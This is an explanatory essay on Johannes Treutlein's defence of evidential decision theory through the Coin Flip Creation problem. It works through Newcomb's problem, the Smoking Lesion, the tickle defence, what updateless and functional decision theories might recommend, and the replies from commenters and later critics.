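# Johannes Treutlein's "Did EDT get it right all along?" and the Coin Flip Creation problem

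## Why were medical cases thought to refute evidential decision theory?

*Did EDT get it right all along?* is an essay that Johannes Treutlein published on 24 January 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed decision theory. Treutlein then worked at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The essay defends evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had performed it, against its best-known counterexamples, a family of medical cases. Treutlein argues that EDT's answer in those cases is correct, using a new thought experiment, the Coin Flip Creation problem, in which a coin flip determines both what you will choose and whether a million dollars is there for you.

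### Newcomb's problem and the two formulas

The medical cases grew out of an older puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor, whom LessWrong writers call Omega, has already forecast your choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box and left the box empty otherwise. Nothing you do now can change the contents.

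| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice part ways here. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act that you expect to cause the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Under both theories the value of an act is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the whole dispute is about the weights. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the formulas side by side. In slightly simplified notation they are:

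EDT: value of act = Σ P(state | act) × utility(act and state)

CDT: value of act = Σ P(state) × utility(act and state)

The states are the ways the world might be, which in Newcomb's problem are "full" and "empty". An evidential reasoner weights each state by its probability given the act, while a causal reasoner uses the same probability for every act, because the act does not influence the state.

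Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). If you one-box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing has an evidential value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you two-box, it is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing has an evidential value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing, and at these stakes it would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%.

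For the causal calculation, let p be your probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a follower of CDT takes both boxes, and usually finds the opaque one empty. Defenders of CDT don't think this counts against their theory. In their view, Omega has decided to pay people for being irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people for believing that the sky is green.

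### The Smoking Lesion and the chewing gum

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, so neither camp could use it to settle much, but medical cases looked more promising. In *Egan and Agents*, Daniel Dohrn observes that they allow a more confident verdict than Newcomb's problem does, and that philosophers usually take them to show that CDT is superior.

The standard medical case is the Smoking Lesion. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. The two are correlated only because an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, separately, a fatal cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop the cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping cancer is worth $1 million. You must decide whether to smoke without being able to observe whether you have the lesion.

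If smoking is a near-certain sign of the lesion, the evidential expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, about $990,000 for abstaining and about $11,000 for smoking. EDT, applied in this simple way, therefore favours abstaining. But abstaining doesn't protect anyone, because whether a person has the lesion is already settled. Someone who abstains gives up a pleasure to receive better news about a fact that abstaining can't change. The philosopher David Lewis called this "managing the news".

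Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replaced smoking with chewing gum, on the ground that smoking really does cause cancer and readers find it hard to forget this. In this story a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. A later study identifies a gene, CGTA, and breaks the deaths down:

| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
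|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Read along either row, gum helps. It lowers the death rate by ten percentage points for carriers of the gene and by three for everybody else, and in the story there is even a test-tube experiment in which saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria responsible. Chewers die more often because carriers are both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. (The invented figures do not quite fit together, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but nothing depends on that.)

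Suppose that 90% of chewers carry the gene and 10% of non-chewers do. An evidential reasoner who decides to chew must expect a risk of death of 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 81%. One who decides not to chew must expect a risk of 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 20%. A causal reasoner uses the same probability of having the gene for both acts. If half the population carries it, the risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without, and chewing gives the lower risk whatever the share of carriers. A friend who heard that you had started chewing gum would have reason to worry about you, even though chewing lowers your risk.

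Nozick had already noticed that such cases pose a problem for one-boxers. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer whether the opaque box is full or empty, just as chewing the gum leaves you safer whether or not you have the gene. Anyone who chews the gum but leaves the $1,000 behind therefore has to explain how the two problems differ. Most two-boxers replied that there is no difference, and that one-boxing is as misguided as refusing the gum. The comparison is even more troubling for defenders of EDT, because the same formula that leads them to one-box, which makes people rich, also leads them to refuse the gum, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

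### One-boxing and smoking

A third group, the logical decision theories, offers such an account. These theories treat a choice as the output of a computation that may also be run elsewhere, for example inside a predictor. The group includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. A UDT agent adopts the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, and then keeps to it. Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory some months after Treutlein's essay.

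Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet if one displays 7336 you can be fairly sure that the other does too, and it would make no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. You and a good predictor are related in the same way. Omega predicts your choice by building an accurate model of how you decide, so in effect your decision procedure also runs in Omega's head. If you suppose that your procedure leads to two-boxing, you must also suppose that Omega's model two-boxes and that the box is therefore empty. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing, just as it does under EDT.

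A lesion does not model anyone or compute anything, and whether you get cancer does not depend on how your deliberation turns out. So when a follower of one of these theories imagines smoking and then imagines abstaining, the probability of cancer is the same either way and only the $1,000 differs. They therefore choose to smoke, and in the chewing gum problem they choose to chew the gum.

Yudkowsky had a separate argument that the two problems differ, which even a causal reasoner should accept. If followers of CDT could bind themselves before Omega makes the prediction, they would commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would cause Omega to fill the box. They would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because no commitment can change their genes.

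This gave logical decision theorists a claim to beat both CDT and EDT. Their agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem, which followers of CDT usually miss, and smokes in the lesion problem, where followers of EDT abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares cite both results as advantages, although they also call the lesion problem "badly confused". Of these two problems, only the medical one supports the claim to beat EDT. If abstaining were the better choice there, EDT would do at least as well in both, without needing a theory of what it means for one computation to depend on another. Treutlein's thesis was therefore provocative on LessWrong, where, according to the essay, a majority, including Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, favoured the causal answer in medical cases.

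### The tickle defence

Many defenders of EDT never accepted that it leads to abstaining. They reply with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Wolfgang Schwarz states it clearly in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to. You can tell whether you have this urge, and if you do, you have already learned that you probably have the lesion. Once you know about the urge, smoking gives you no further evidence about the lesion, so P(lesion | urge and smoking) = P(lesion | urge). In other words, the urge "screens off" the act from the lesion.

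Suppose that 90% of people who feel the urge have the lesion, and that it is equally common among the smokers and abstainers in this group. If you feel the urge, your chance of escaping cancer is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8%, whether or not you smoke. Abstaining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so EDT favours smoking. EDT also favours smoking for someone who introspects and notices no urge, though their chance of escaping cancer is higher.

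The defence works only if you can observe whatever moves you. Lewis objected that people often cannot. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choice, or they may be unable to tell how strong those desires are, and a theory of rational choice should apply to them too. Ahmed suggests that such people would find out by deliberating, because as you become confident that you will smoke, you learn that you have the desire. Schwarz thinks this knowledge comes too late. While you are only somewhat confident that you will smoke, the thought that you will is still bad news, and EDT still counts it against smoking. Once you are certain, it is no longer news, but by then you have made up your mind. Schwarz also denies that a rational agent must know their own desires. Decision theory requires you to choose what is best by your actual beliefs and desires, and you can do that without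 being able to report them.

Eells had tried to solve this problem with a more elaborate version, the metatickle defence, in which an agent treats their own tentative decision as evidence, reconsiders, and continues until their view settles. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation about Newcomb's problem as a process in which the agent drifts towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. In his model, the correlation between act and box fades only as the agent approaches certainty about what they will do. From many starting points, the agent gets stuck leaning towards one box and never quite decides, so their view doesn't settle where Eells wanted.

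Huttegger changes one assumption. In this model the correlation keeps shrinking for as long as deliberation lasts, even when the two acts look equally good, because the agent is still learning about their own inclinations. Deliberation therefore doesn't get stuck at that point. It ends in two-boxing, so EDT and CDT agree. The result holds for an agent who acts with "integrity", meaning that their choice depends only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. If hidden factors also influence the choice, some correlation can survive, and the theories can still disagree. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends the model to problems in which decisions are unstable and finds that it yields no resolute answer under a plausible account of the tickle.

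Even where Eells's defence works, the same reasoning leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which loses the result that had made EDT attractive. Yudkowsky remarks that one would like to use the defence in the gum case but not in Newcomb's problem, and that nobody had given a principled reason for doing so.

Treutlein instead thinks that as long as you don't know what you want, you should use the evidence and abstain. But Treutlein grants that if the lesion works by changing your desires, and you can observe them, your act gives you no further evidence about your health.

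### Oesterheld's Two-Boxing Gene

Defending that position requires making abstention look sensible. A few LessWrong writers had tried to do this by moving the structure of the medical cases into a setting where people already like the evidential answer. The essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* describes a game with two buttons. Omega, who is reliable, says that everyone who presses A carries a gene for living to 100, and that everyone who presses B carries a gene for dying of cancer at around 40. The essay predicts that most people would press A and even pay to do so, though pressing a button can't alter a gene.

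Caspar Oesterheld made the comparison more exact in 2015, in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In his version, a study has found that most people who two-box in problems of this kind have a certain gene, and that one-boxers lack it. Omega offers you the usual boxes, but reads your DNA instead of simulating you, and fills the opaque box if the gene is absent. The gene corresponds to CGTA in the gum story, the extra $1,000 to the benefit of chewing, and the missing million to the abscess. Oesterheld presumed that most readers would one-box here, and asked why the same readers would chew the gum.

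Wei Dai replied that the answer depends on how Omega came to look at that particular gene. If Omega picked a human gene at random and it happened to correlate with two-boxing, then the number of full boxes, and who gets them, is the same whatever UDT agents decide, so they should two-box and collect the extra $1,000. But Omega might instead have searched for the most common gene that correlates with two-boxing. In that case, if UDT agents two-box, the gene that makes people UDT agents may be the one Omega finds, and they will all find the opaque box empty. If they one-box, their gene won't correlate with two-boxing, so Omega won't pick it and they will get the million. Their decision then helps determine what Omega looks at, much as it would if Omega were simulating them. Dai suspected that people drawn to one-boxing are implicitly assuming such a search. In the gum problem, nobody searches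 for a gene that correlates with chewing and then gives its carriers abscesses, so a UDT agent can chew gum.

Oesterheld was not persuaded, because if Omega mostly reads other genes at random, the two-boxing gene hardly affects the money, whereas the body always reads CGTA. But Dai had found a real gap in Oesterheld's story, which doesn't specify how the gene and the choice came to be correlated. Without that detail, a logical decision theorist can one-box in Oesterheld's problem and still chew gum in the medical one. Treutlein filled the gap by specifying in the problem that a coin flip causes the correlation.

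## What is the Coin Flip Creation problem, and what does each theory do in it?

Treutlein's problem uses the same two boxes as Newcomb's. Omega, which never lies and always predicts correctly, tells you that it flipped a coin on the day it created you. If the coin landed heads, Omega built you so that you would one-box in this very problem, and it put $1 million in the opaque box. If the coin landed tails, Omega built you so that you would two-box, and it left the opaque box empty. You choose whether to take one box or both without knowing how the coin landed.

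Omega doesn't explain how it ensured your choice. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein allows that Omega may have put CDT or EDT into your source code, or just added one hard-coded rule on top of a "messy human brain". So you can't infer how the coin landed from the decision theory you believe in. Someone who finds EDT convincing may still have a rule that makes them take both boxes.

### From the lesion to the coin

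Each part of the problem has a counterpart in the Smoking Lesion:

| | Smoking Lesion | Coin Flip Creation |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | You have the lesion | The coin landed tails |
| Act it produces | Smoking | Two-boxing |
| Sure benefit of the act | The pleasure of smoking | An extra $1,000 |
| Bad outcome it produces | Cancer | An empty opaque box |

In both cases, a physical event determines what you will do and whether the bad outcome occurs, and your act doesn't affect that outcome. Omega fills the box according to the coin, so it doesn't need to predict your choice, even if it is an excellent predictor.

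The coin flip is also the source of the correlation, which Oesterheld's story left unexplained. Wei Dai's suspicion that Omega had searched for a suitable gene has no obvious counterpart here, because nobody's choice can influence how a coin landed before they existed.

Treutlein also made the coin affect how you decide. A lesion would more plausibly affect what a smoker wants, and the smoker might then notice a craving, which is all the tickle defence needs. If the coin led Omega to install a decision rule in you, you might have no craving to notice.

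### The numbers

Treutlein gives no calculation, but one can be derived from the problem. The coin lands heads for every one-boxer and tails for every two-boxer, so for an evidential reasoner the probability that the opaque box is full is 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing. A causal reasoner uses the same probability for both acts, which is one half if the coin is fair.

| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
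|---|---|---|
| EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 |

EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000, and CDT favours two-boxing by the usual $1,000.

CDT's expected payoff of $501,000 includes a half chance of $1,001,000, which nobody in the problem receives. In the comments under the essay, Treutlein wrote that CDT combines states of the world with acts that never occur in them, while EDT compares only histories that are at least consistent. A commenter had pointed out that every decision theory assumes you could take any of the available acts, and Treutlein conceded that his own point was weak and did not bear on which theory to prefer.

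The evidential verdict doesn't require your act to match the coin perfectly. Suppose Omega's method of creation sometimes fails, so your act matches the coin with probability q, whichever way the coin lands. The evidential value of one-boxing is then q × $1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000. At q = 0.9, these are $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing is better whenever q is greater than 0.5005, the same threshold as for Omega's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. The causal comparison doesn't involve q.

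### The argument

Treutlein uses the problem to argue for a conclusion about medicine. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, one-boxing is the right choice.
2. The problem has the same structure as the Smoking Lesion and the other medical Newcomb problems.
3. So the evidential choice is right in the medical problems too, and they are not counterexamples to EDT.

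The argument for the first step is that everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. For the second step, Treutlein points out that, as far as the two stories specify, the coin is connected to two-boxing in the same way the gene is connected to smoking.

The argument is aimed at people who would smoke in the Smoking Lesion but are drawn to one-boxing in Coin Flip Creation. They have to find a difference between the cases or change one of their answers, but the argument doesn't require them to change their answer about smoking. A follower of functional decision theory, for instance, can smoke in the Smoking Lesion and two-box in Coin Flip Creation. *No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along*, a LessWrong reply from 2022, defends two-boxing for an agent created after tails, but mainly objects that Coin Flip Creation isn't a proper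 decision problem, because the coin has already settled the choice.

Treutlein also aimed, more ambitiously, to describe a problem that EDT gets right and every causal and logical decision theory gets wrong. Whether Coin Flip Creation is such a problem depends on what the logical theories recommend in it, which turned out to be hard to say.

### Why a coin is not a copy of you

Treutlein is fairly definite that an agent following timeless decision theory takes both boxes. Such an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because Omega's model runs the same computation as the agent, but a coin doesn't run anybody's decision procedure. The agent may not know what its algorithm will output or how the coin landed, but only the first is uncertainty about the result of a computation, since the coin flip is a physical event. Because there is no causal or logical link from the decision to the box, the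 agent treats the contents as fixed and takes the extra $1,000.

Treutlein suspected that an updateless agent would do the same, and took the reason from AlephNeil, a LessWrong writer who had discussed UDT and the Smoking Lesion. AlephNeil reasoned that if the lesion makes people smoke without changing what they want, it must have determined part of their source code before they had any control over it. A UDT agent wants to "wipe the slate clean" and delete that part before deciding what code to write, so it would disregard the correlation between the lesion and the choice.

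Treutlein thinks this is a mistake. An agent may be able to change its own source code, but physical causes also determine that change, so it can correlate with events that aren't copies of the agent's algorithm, such as the coin flip. A UDT agent that reasons as if it could discard this correlation will take both boxes, and by the terms of the problem its opaque box will be empty.

Being updateless doesn't seem to help either, because no commitment you make before the flip can change how the coin lands. You have a 50% chance of becoming a one-boxer and a 50% chance of becoming a two-boxer. If the value of early commitment is what separates Newcomb's problem from the chewing gum problem, as Yudkowsky argued, then the Coin Flip Creation belongs in the same category as the chewing gum problem.

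All of this is tentative. Treutlein admits to being unsure how UDT works and suggests that a UDT agent might instead reason that if it one-boxes, it is the kind of agent Omega would never create after tails, so no tails world could contain it. It would then one-box, but Treutlein asks why it wouldn't also refrain from smoking. Treutlein makes a similar point about proof-based decision theory, in which an agent acts on what it can prove about the results of its acts. Such an agent might well one-box, but then it is unclear what the theory offers over plain EDT, apart from updatelessness.

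So the essay doesn't need to settle what UDT recommends. If a logical theory recommends two-boxing, its followers don't get the million. If it recommends one-boxing, it seems to also recommend abstaining in the Smoking Lesion, and then the medical cases no longer give it an advantage over EDT.

### Version 2

To reinforce the point, Treutlein changes how Omega fills the box in Version 2 of the problem. Omega flips the coin and creates you as before, but then simulates your decision, as in Newcomb's original problem, and puts in the million only if the simulated you takes one box.

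After heads, Omega creates a one-boxer, the simulation one-boxes and the box is full. After tails, Omega creates a two-boxer, the simulation two-boxes and the box is empty. Everyone makes the same choice as before and gets the same amount of money, so the evidential values are still $1,000,000 and $1,000. A CDT agent still takes both boxes because the contents are fixed before it chooses. But Omega now also runs the agent's decision procedure, so a UDT agent would probably one-box. Treutlein finds it odd that the best choice should change when the correlation between choice and payoff has not changed.

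A logical decision theorist can reply that they already treat Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion differently, even when the evidential values are identical, because the box depends on their decision procedure and the lesion doesn't. Version 2 sets up the same contrast within a single story. The two versions give the same winnings only because Omega's method of creation is perfect, which guarantees what the simulation will show. Suppose instead that one creature in ten acts against its coin, and that Omega's simulation is still accurate. In the original version, the box follows the coin, so a one-boxer finds it full only 90% of the time, and a two-boxer created after heads gets $1,001,000. In Version 2, the box follows the simulation, so every one-boxer finds the million and every two-boxer finds the opaque box empty.

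### Could an updateless agent one-box?

Some of the people who knew UDT best thought that Treutlein had its answer wrong. One commenter, who had spent years expressing UDT in logical formulas and applying it to every problem they could find, held that an egoistic UDT agent would one-box. The setup makes it provable that if you one-box, there is money in the opaque box. In the commenter's view, a UDT agent needs only this conditional statement, not a proof that the box contains money or that it will one-box, because it chooses by comparing what follows from each act. The commenter added that they would be very surprised to find a sharp conflict between UDT and EDT with a good argument for EDT's side.

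Treutlein asked whether an agent could use the same kind of proof to show that people who don't smoke can't have the gene, or are less likely to have it. The commenter wouldn't give a clear answer until someone restated the Smoking Lesion in terms of Omega and specified whether the agent was an egoist. This caution is understandable, since the proof in the coin case relies on a perfect match between act and coin, while the Smoking Lesion offers only a statistical correlation, from which nothing definite follows about any one smoker. Treutlein answered that the Coin Flip Creation was meant to be such a restatement, and guessed that the Smoking Lesion would stop counting against EDT once someone made it unambiguous.

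Vladimir Nesov also arrived at one-boxing, but by a different argument. He treats a UDT agent as an abstract process that doesn't belong to any particular world. Worlds can contain instances of it, either by running its program or by reasoning about it, and it controls events through those instances. Usually the agent can first identify which events it controls and then choose a strategy. In the Coin Flip Creation, however, the agent is choosing which world to inhabit, because its strategy affects where it has instances. If it would one-box, Omega can't use it in the tails world and has to put a different agent there, and if it would two-box, Omega can't use it in the heads world.

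Nesov thought that the heads world seemed "a bit better", partly because the agent in the other world might be crazier and put money to worse use. An altruistic agent that expected its counterpart to spend the money about as well would have no reason to prefer either act. If Omega told the agent how the coin had landed, the agent should two-box after tails and one-box after heads, since only an agent with that policy could exist in both worlds.

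Nesov's account weakens the claim that the decision has no bearing on the coin's effects. The agent can't change how the coin landed, but to carry out its plan, Omega has to know what an algorithm will do before installing it. The algorithm's output therefore determines which coin result Omega can install it for. This resembles the search that Wei Dai suspected behind the Two-Boxing Gene, except that Omega selects agents to suit the coin.

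Treutlein found this plausible and asked why it shouldn't apply to smoking. By abstaining, a UDT agent might make it more likely that its instances are in worlds where it lacks the gene. Otherwise, Treutlein argued, no study could find a correlation between UDT agents' genes and their smoking. If the people in the study followed other theories or didn't know its results, a UDT agent should smoke. But so should an EDT agent, because it would take those differences into account and conclude that the study's figures didn't apply to it.

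If this reasoning holds in general, a UDT agent weighs its acts by conditional probabilities, as an EDT agent does. UDT would then become updateless EDT, in which the agent chooses the policy with the highest conditional expected value before it observes anything. Treutlein said this would be a relief, because EDT seemed easier to formalise.

### Gamma rays

Treutlein tested the idea on an example from a post by Nate Soares. In the example, an agent chooses between a red box and a green box, and as far as it knows, it picks green only when gamma rays have hit it. An agent that reasons about where it will have instances would conclude that picking green puts it in a world with gamma rays, so it would take the red box.

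Soares uses examples of this kind as objections to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a vanishingly small probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If she follows EDT and believes that she almost always takes $1, then whenever she takes $100, a ray must have hit her. Including the damage from the ray, taking the $100 has an evidential value of −$900. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief about herself remains true.

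In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein attribute the error in a similar case to conditioning on the act. This brings in correlations with whatever might in fact lead the agent to perform it, which have nothing to do with what would happen if she did. Treutlein accepted the unattractive answer for this version of UDT, provided the gamma rays and the coin did not differ in principle.

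There may be one. The EDT agent's belief about cosmic rays is true only because she acts on it. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a follower of CDT or functional decision theory who heard the same warning would take the $100 anyway and prove the warning false. Nobody can break the correlation in the Coin Flip Creation this way, because Omega has ensured that only agents created after the coin landed heads one-box, whatever theory they follow. An agent that trusted a correlation only if her own choice couldn't break it would one-box in the Coin Flip Creation and still take the $100. Her choice in the Smoking Lesion is less clear, because the usual story doesn't specify whether the correlation would persist among people who had heard about it and reasoned this way.

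### Many worlds

So far, the problem assumes a single world and an agent who cares only about their own winnings. The essay also considers a quantum coin that produces equal numbers of heads worlds and tails worlds, each with a version of you.

An egoist who follows EDT still one-boxes, because this reveals that they are in a heads world. Treutlein presumed that an egoistic UDT agent would two-box, as in the single-world case. He considers an altruist who cares equally about all the versions to be indifferent, at least in theory, under both EDT and UDT. Half of the versions always one-box and get $1,000,000, and the other half always two-box and get $1,000, so each pair of worlds contains $1,001,000 whatever you do. You can affect only which group you belong to. In practice, an altruist might care somewhat less about versions whose decision-making Omega had tampered with, since they would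 use the money less effectively.

The commenter who had defended one-boxing with a proof objected to Treutlein's names for the two kinds of agent, "copy-egoists" and "copy-altruists", because Omega creates different agents after heads and after tails, not copies. The commenter also said that the number of worlds shouldn't matter to UDT, and that an altruistic UDT agent would be indifferent even with an ordinary coin and a single world. Treutlein agreed that the names were misleading and that the number of worlds was irrelevant to UDT.

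## Does someone created to choose one way have a choice at all?

Many people object that the Coin Flip Creation problem leaves you nothing to decide. If Omega created you to take both boxes, you will take both, so asking what you should do seems pointless.

Treutlein answers in *Did EDT get it right all along?* that everyone is always in the position of someone created to choose one way. Physics fixes what people do just as source code fixes what a program does, so we all have a "creator" in the relevant sense. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, where Omega has already made its prediction and the course of your deliberation is already determined.

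Knowing that something has settled your choice doesn't tell you what to choose. Treutlein thinks that even an agent with complete knowledge of its own source code must treat its act as uncertain while it deliberates, or it could not compare its options. EDT calculates the probability that the opaque box is full given two-boxing as P(full and two-box) divided by P(two-box). If you are certain that you will one-box, this means dividing by zero, so two-boxing has no defined evidential value. You therefore deliberate as if you had a choice, and when you make it you "find out" what you were always going to do.

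Treutlein concedes that the story doesn't look like a decision problem from the outside, because an impartial observer would just see Omega forcing you to pick. It also doesn't bear directly on which decision theory to build into an AI, since nobody would flip a coin before building one. The essay's claim is about the view from the inside, where an agent that doesn't know how the coin landed can learn this from its own act. Treutlein asks why the agent, or a future AI, shouldn't use that information.

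But Omega's creatures, unlike ordinary deterministic agents, will ignore whatever you tell them. An ordinary deterministic agent can still respond to what it hears, including an argument that one act is better than another, so you can imagine it asking you what to do and then doing it. A commenter made this point in 2022 under *No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along*, and doubted that such creatures count as agents, at least where this act is concerned. Heighn, the LessWrong user who wrote the post, was more willing to count them as agents, arguing that if Omega works by installing a decision theory that produces the required act, it is only doing what any programmer of an agent does.

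### Three gurus and six children

A comment under Treutlein's essay illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Three gurus raise orphans. One teaches them CDT, another EDT, and the third a logical decision theory. Omega flips its coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each guru one heads child and one tails child.

When the children face the boxes, the two who learned CDT try to take both. The tails child succeeds and gets $1,000, but the heads child mysteriously ends up with only the opaque box and gets the million. The two who learned EDT try to take only the opaque box. The heads child succeeds and gets the million, while the tails child somehow takes both boxes and gets $1,000. In the last pair, too, the heads child gets the million and the tails child gets $1,000.

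Each pair therefore earns $1,001,000, an average of $500,500 per child, whatever their guru taught. The commenter concludes that EDT doesn't deserve credit for the heads children's success, because one of the tails children also believed in EDT and wanted to one-box but couldn't. In Newcomb's problem, the teaching would make a difference. With a perfect predictor, the EDT guru's pupils would each get $1,000,000 and the CDT guru's pupils would each get $1,000.

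Treutlein replied that Omega could have decided in advance which teaching a child would find convincing, so that heads children come to believe in one-boxing and tails children do not. Nobody would then want to do one thing and find themselves doing another. Treutlein added, with a smiley, that a reader who was still unconvinced might be living in the tails world.

This removes the odd gap between intending and acting, but it doesn't change the averages. Suppose Omega makes the heads children receptive to EDT and the tails children resistant to it. Believers in EDT will then all be rich, and believers in CDT will all be poor. Yet a guru who taught EDT to more of Omega's children would not create any more millionaires, because the coin has already determined both who gets the money and who finds the lessons persuasive.

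Treutlein also argued that the objection would apply to Newcomb's problem. If Omega had made its prediction ten years ago and you had studied with a guru since, you would feel just as free as if the prediction were ten minutes old. Omega would have taken the guru into account.

The commenter answered that it depends on what Omega predicted. If Omega reliably predicts what you in particular will do, it knew about your studies, and your choice still depends logically on the same reasoning as its prediction, so you should one-box. If Omega only worked out whether your younger self would have one-boxed in the traditional problem, your present reasoning has no such link to the box, and you should take both. If it worked out what your younger self would have done in this delayed version, there is a link again, because you can't tell whether you are looking at real boxes or are the version of you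 in Omega's imagination. Treutlein basically agreed and saw no conflict with the essay's main points. But this dependence is missing from the original Coin Flip Creation, where the coin determines what is in the box.

Treutlein and the commenter also disagreed about what determinism implies for causal reasoning. CDT imagines your act as independent of its causes, which Treutlein thought was already a kind of violation of determinism. Imagining an influence on the past would then be no worse than imagining one on the future. The commenter's counterexample was a thermostat, which reads a sensor and switches on a heater, and so influences the future while obeying physics. The influence doesn't run backwards, since switching the heater on by hand affects the thermostat only by warming the room.

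### Opportunities and decisions

The guru experiment relies on a familiar distinction in the academic debate. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells separates doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions. He imagines a game called Bluecomb, with the usual two boxes, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer but foolishly leaves $1,000 behind each time, while Green gets all the money available.

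Wells contrasts this with a game in which you can judge people's decisions by their winnings. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and you can pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Both groups get the cheque equally often, so only their decisions can explain the difference.

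Comparing one-boxers with two-boxers in the Coin Flip Creation means comparing heads people with tails people, which is like comparing Blue with Green. The members of each of the gurus' pairs do have equal opportunities, and they do equally well. By Wells's standard, then, Treutlein's observation that every one-boxer leaves with a million doesn't show that one-boxing is rational, nor does the tie between the gurus' pairs show that two-boxing is.

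Even EDT recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb if you know your eye colour, because one-boxing then gives you no new information. The Coin Flip Creation is more like a version of Bluecomb in which people don't know their eye colour. That ignorance is why EDT favours one-boxing there, but it doesn't make the opportunities any more equal.

Wells thinks the usual case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem fails for the same reason. If the predictor works from a brain scan, it rewards people for a neural property, much as the observer rewards them for blue eyes. Someone impressed by the three gurus need not accept this. In Newcomb's problem, pupils who learn EDT do find more money in their boxes than pupils who learn CDT, which leaves open whether they have better luck or better judgement.

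Wells also describes a game with equal opportunities in which EDT does worse. It adds a predictor and a light to the cheque game. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected you to buy. In the other two cases, whether the light is on depends on a coin toss. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

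Suppose the predictor is perfect. An evidential agent who looks at the light will buy the box whatever the light shows. If the light is on, for example, buying is a sure sign of the cheque and so of a $3,000 gain, while taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an expected gain of about $2,667. The agent foresees this, so it pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000 on average. If we judge decision theories by their winnings, this game counts against EDT.

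### Which procedure would you want to run?

Heighn reaches a similar conclusion in a post using functional decision theory, whose followers two-box here. After tails, two-boxing earns $1,000 instead of nothing. After heads, Omega has replaced the theory with something that one-boxes, so the choice doesn't count against the theory. A commenter on Treutlein's essay makes the same defence and asks what the tails agent could have done differently. Following EDT wouldn't have helped, because Omega would have altered an EDT agent to two-box as well.

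Heighn thinks the useful question in Newcomb's problem is which decision procedure you would want to run. You would clearly want one that one-boxes, because Omega examines your procedure before filling the box. In the Coin Flip Creation, the coin determines both your procedure and your payoff, so Heighn thinks the question doesn't make sense. Heighn makes the same objection to Version 2, because the coin has already determined what Omega will simulate.

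Heighn's two claims are hard to reconcile, because if no answer to the problem is right or wrong, functional decision theory can't be right to two-box in it. But either claim would block Treutlein's argument, which depends on one-boxing being the right choice.

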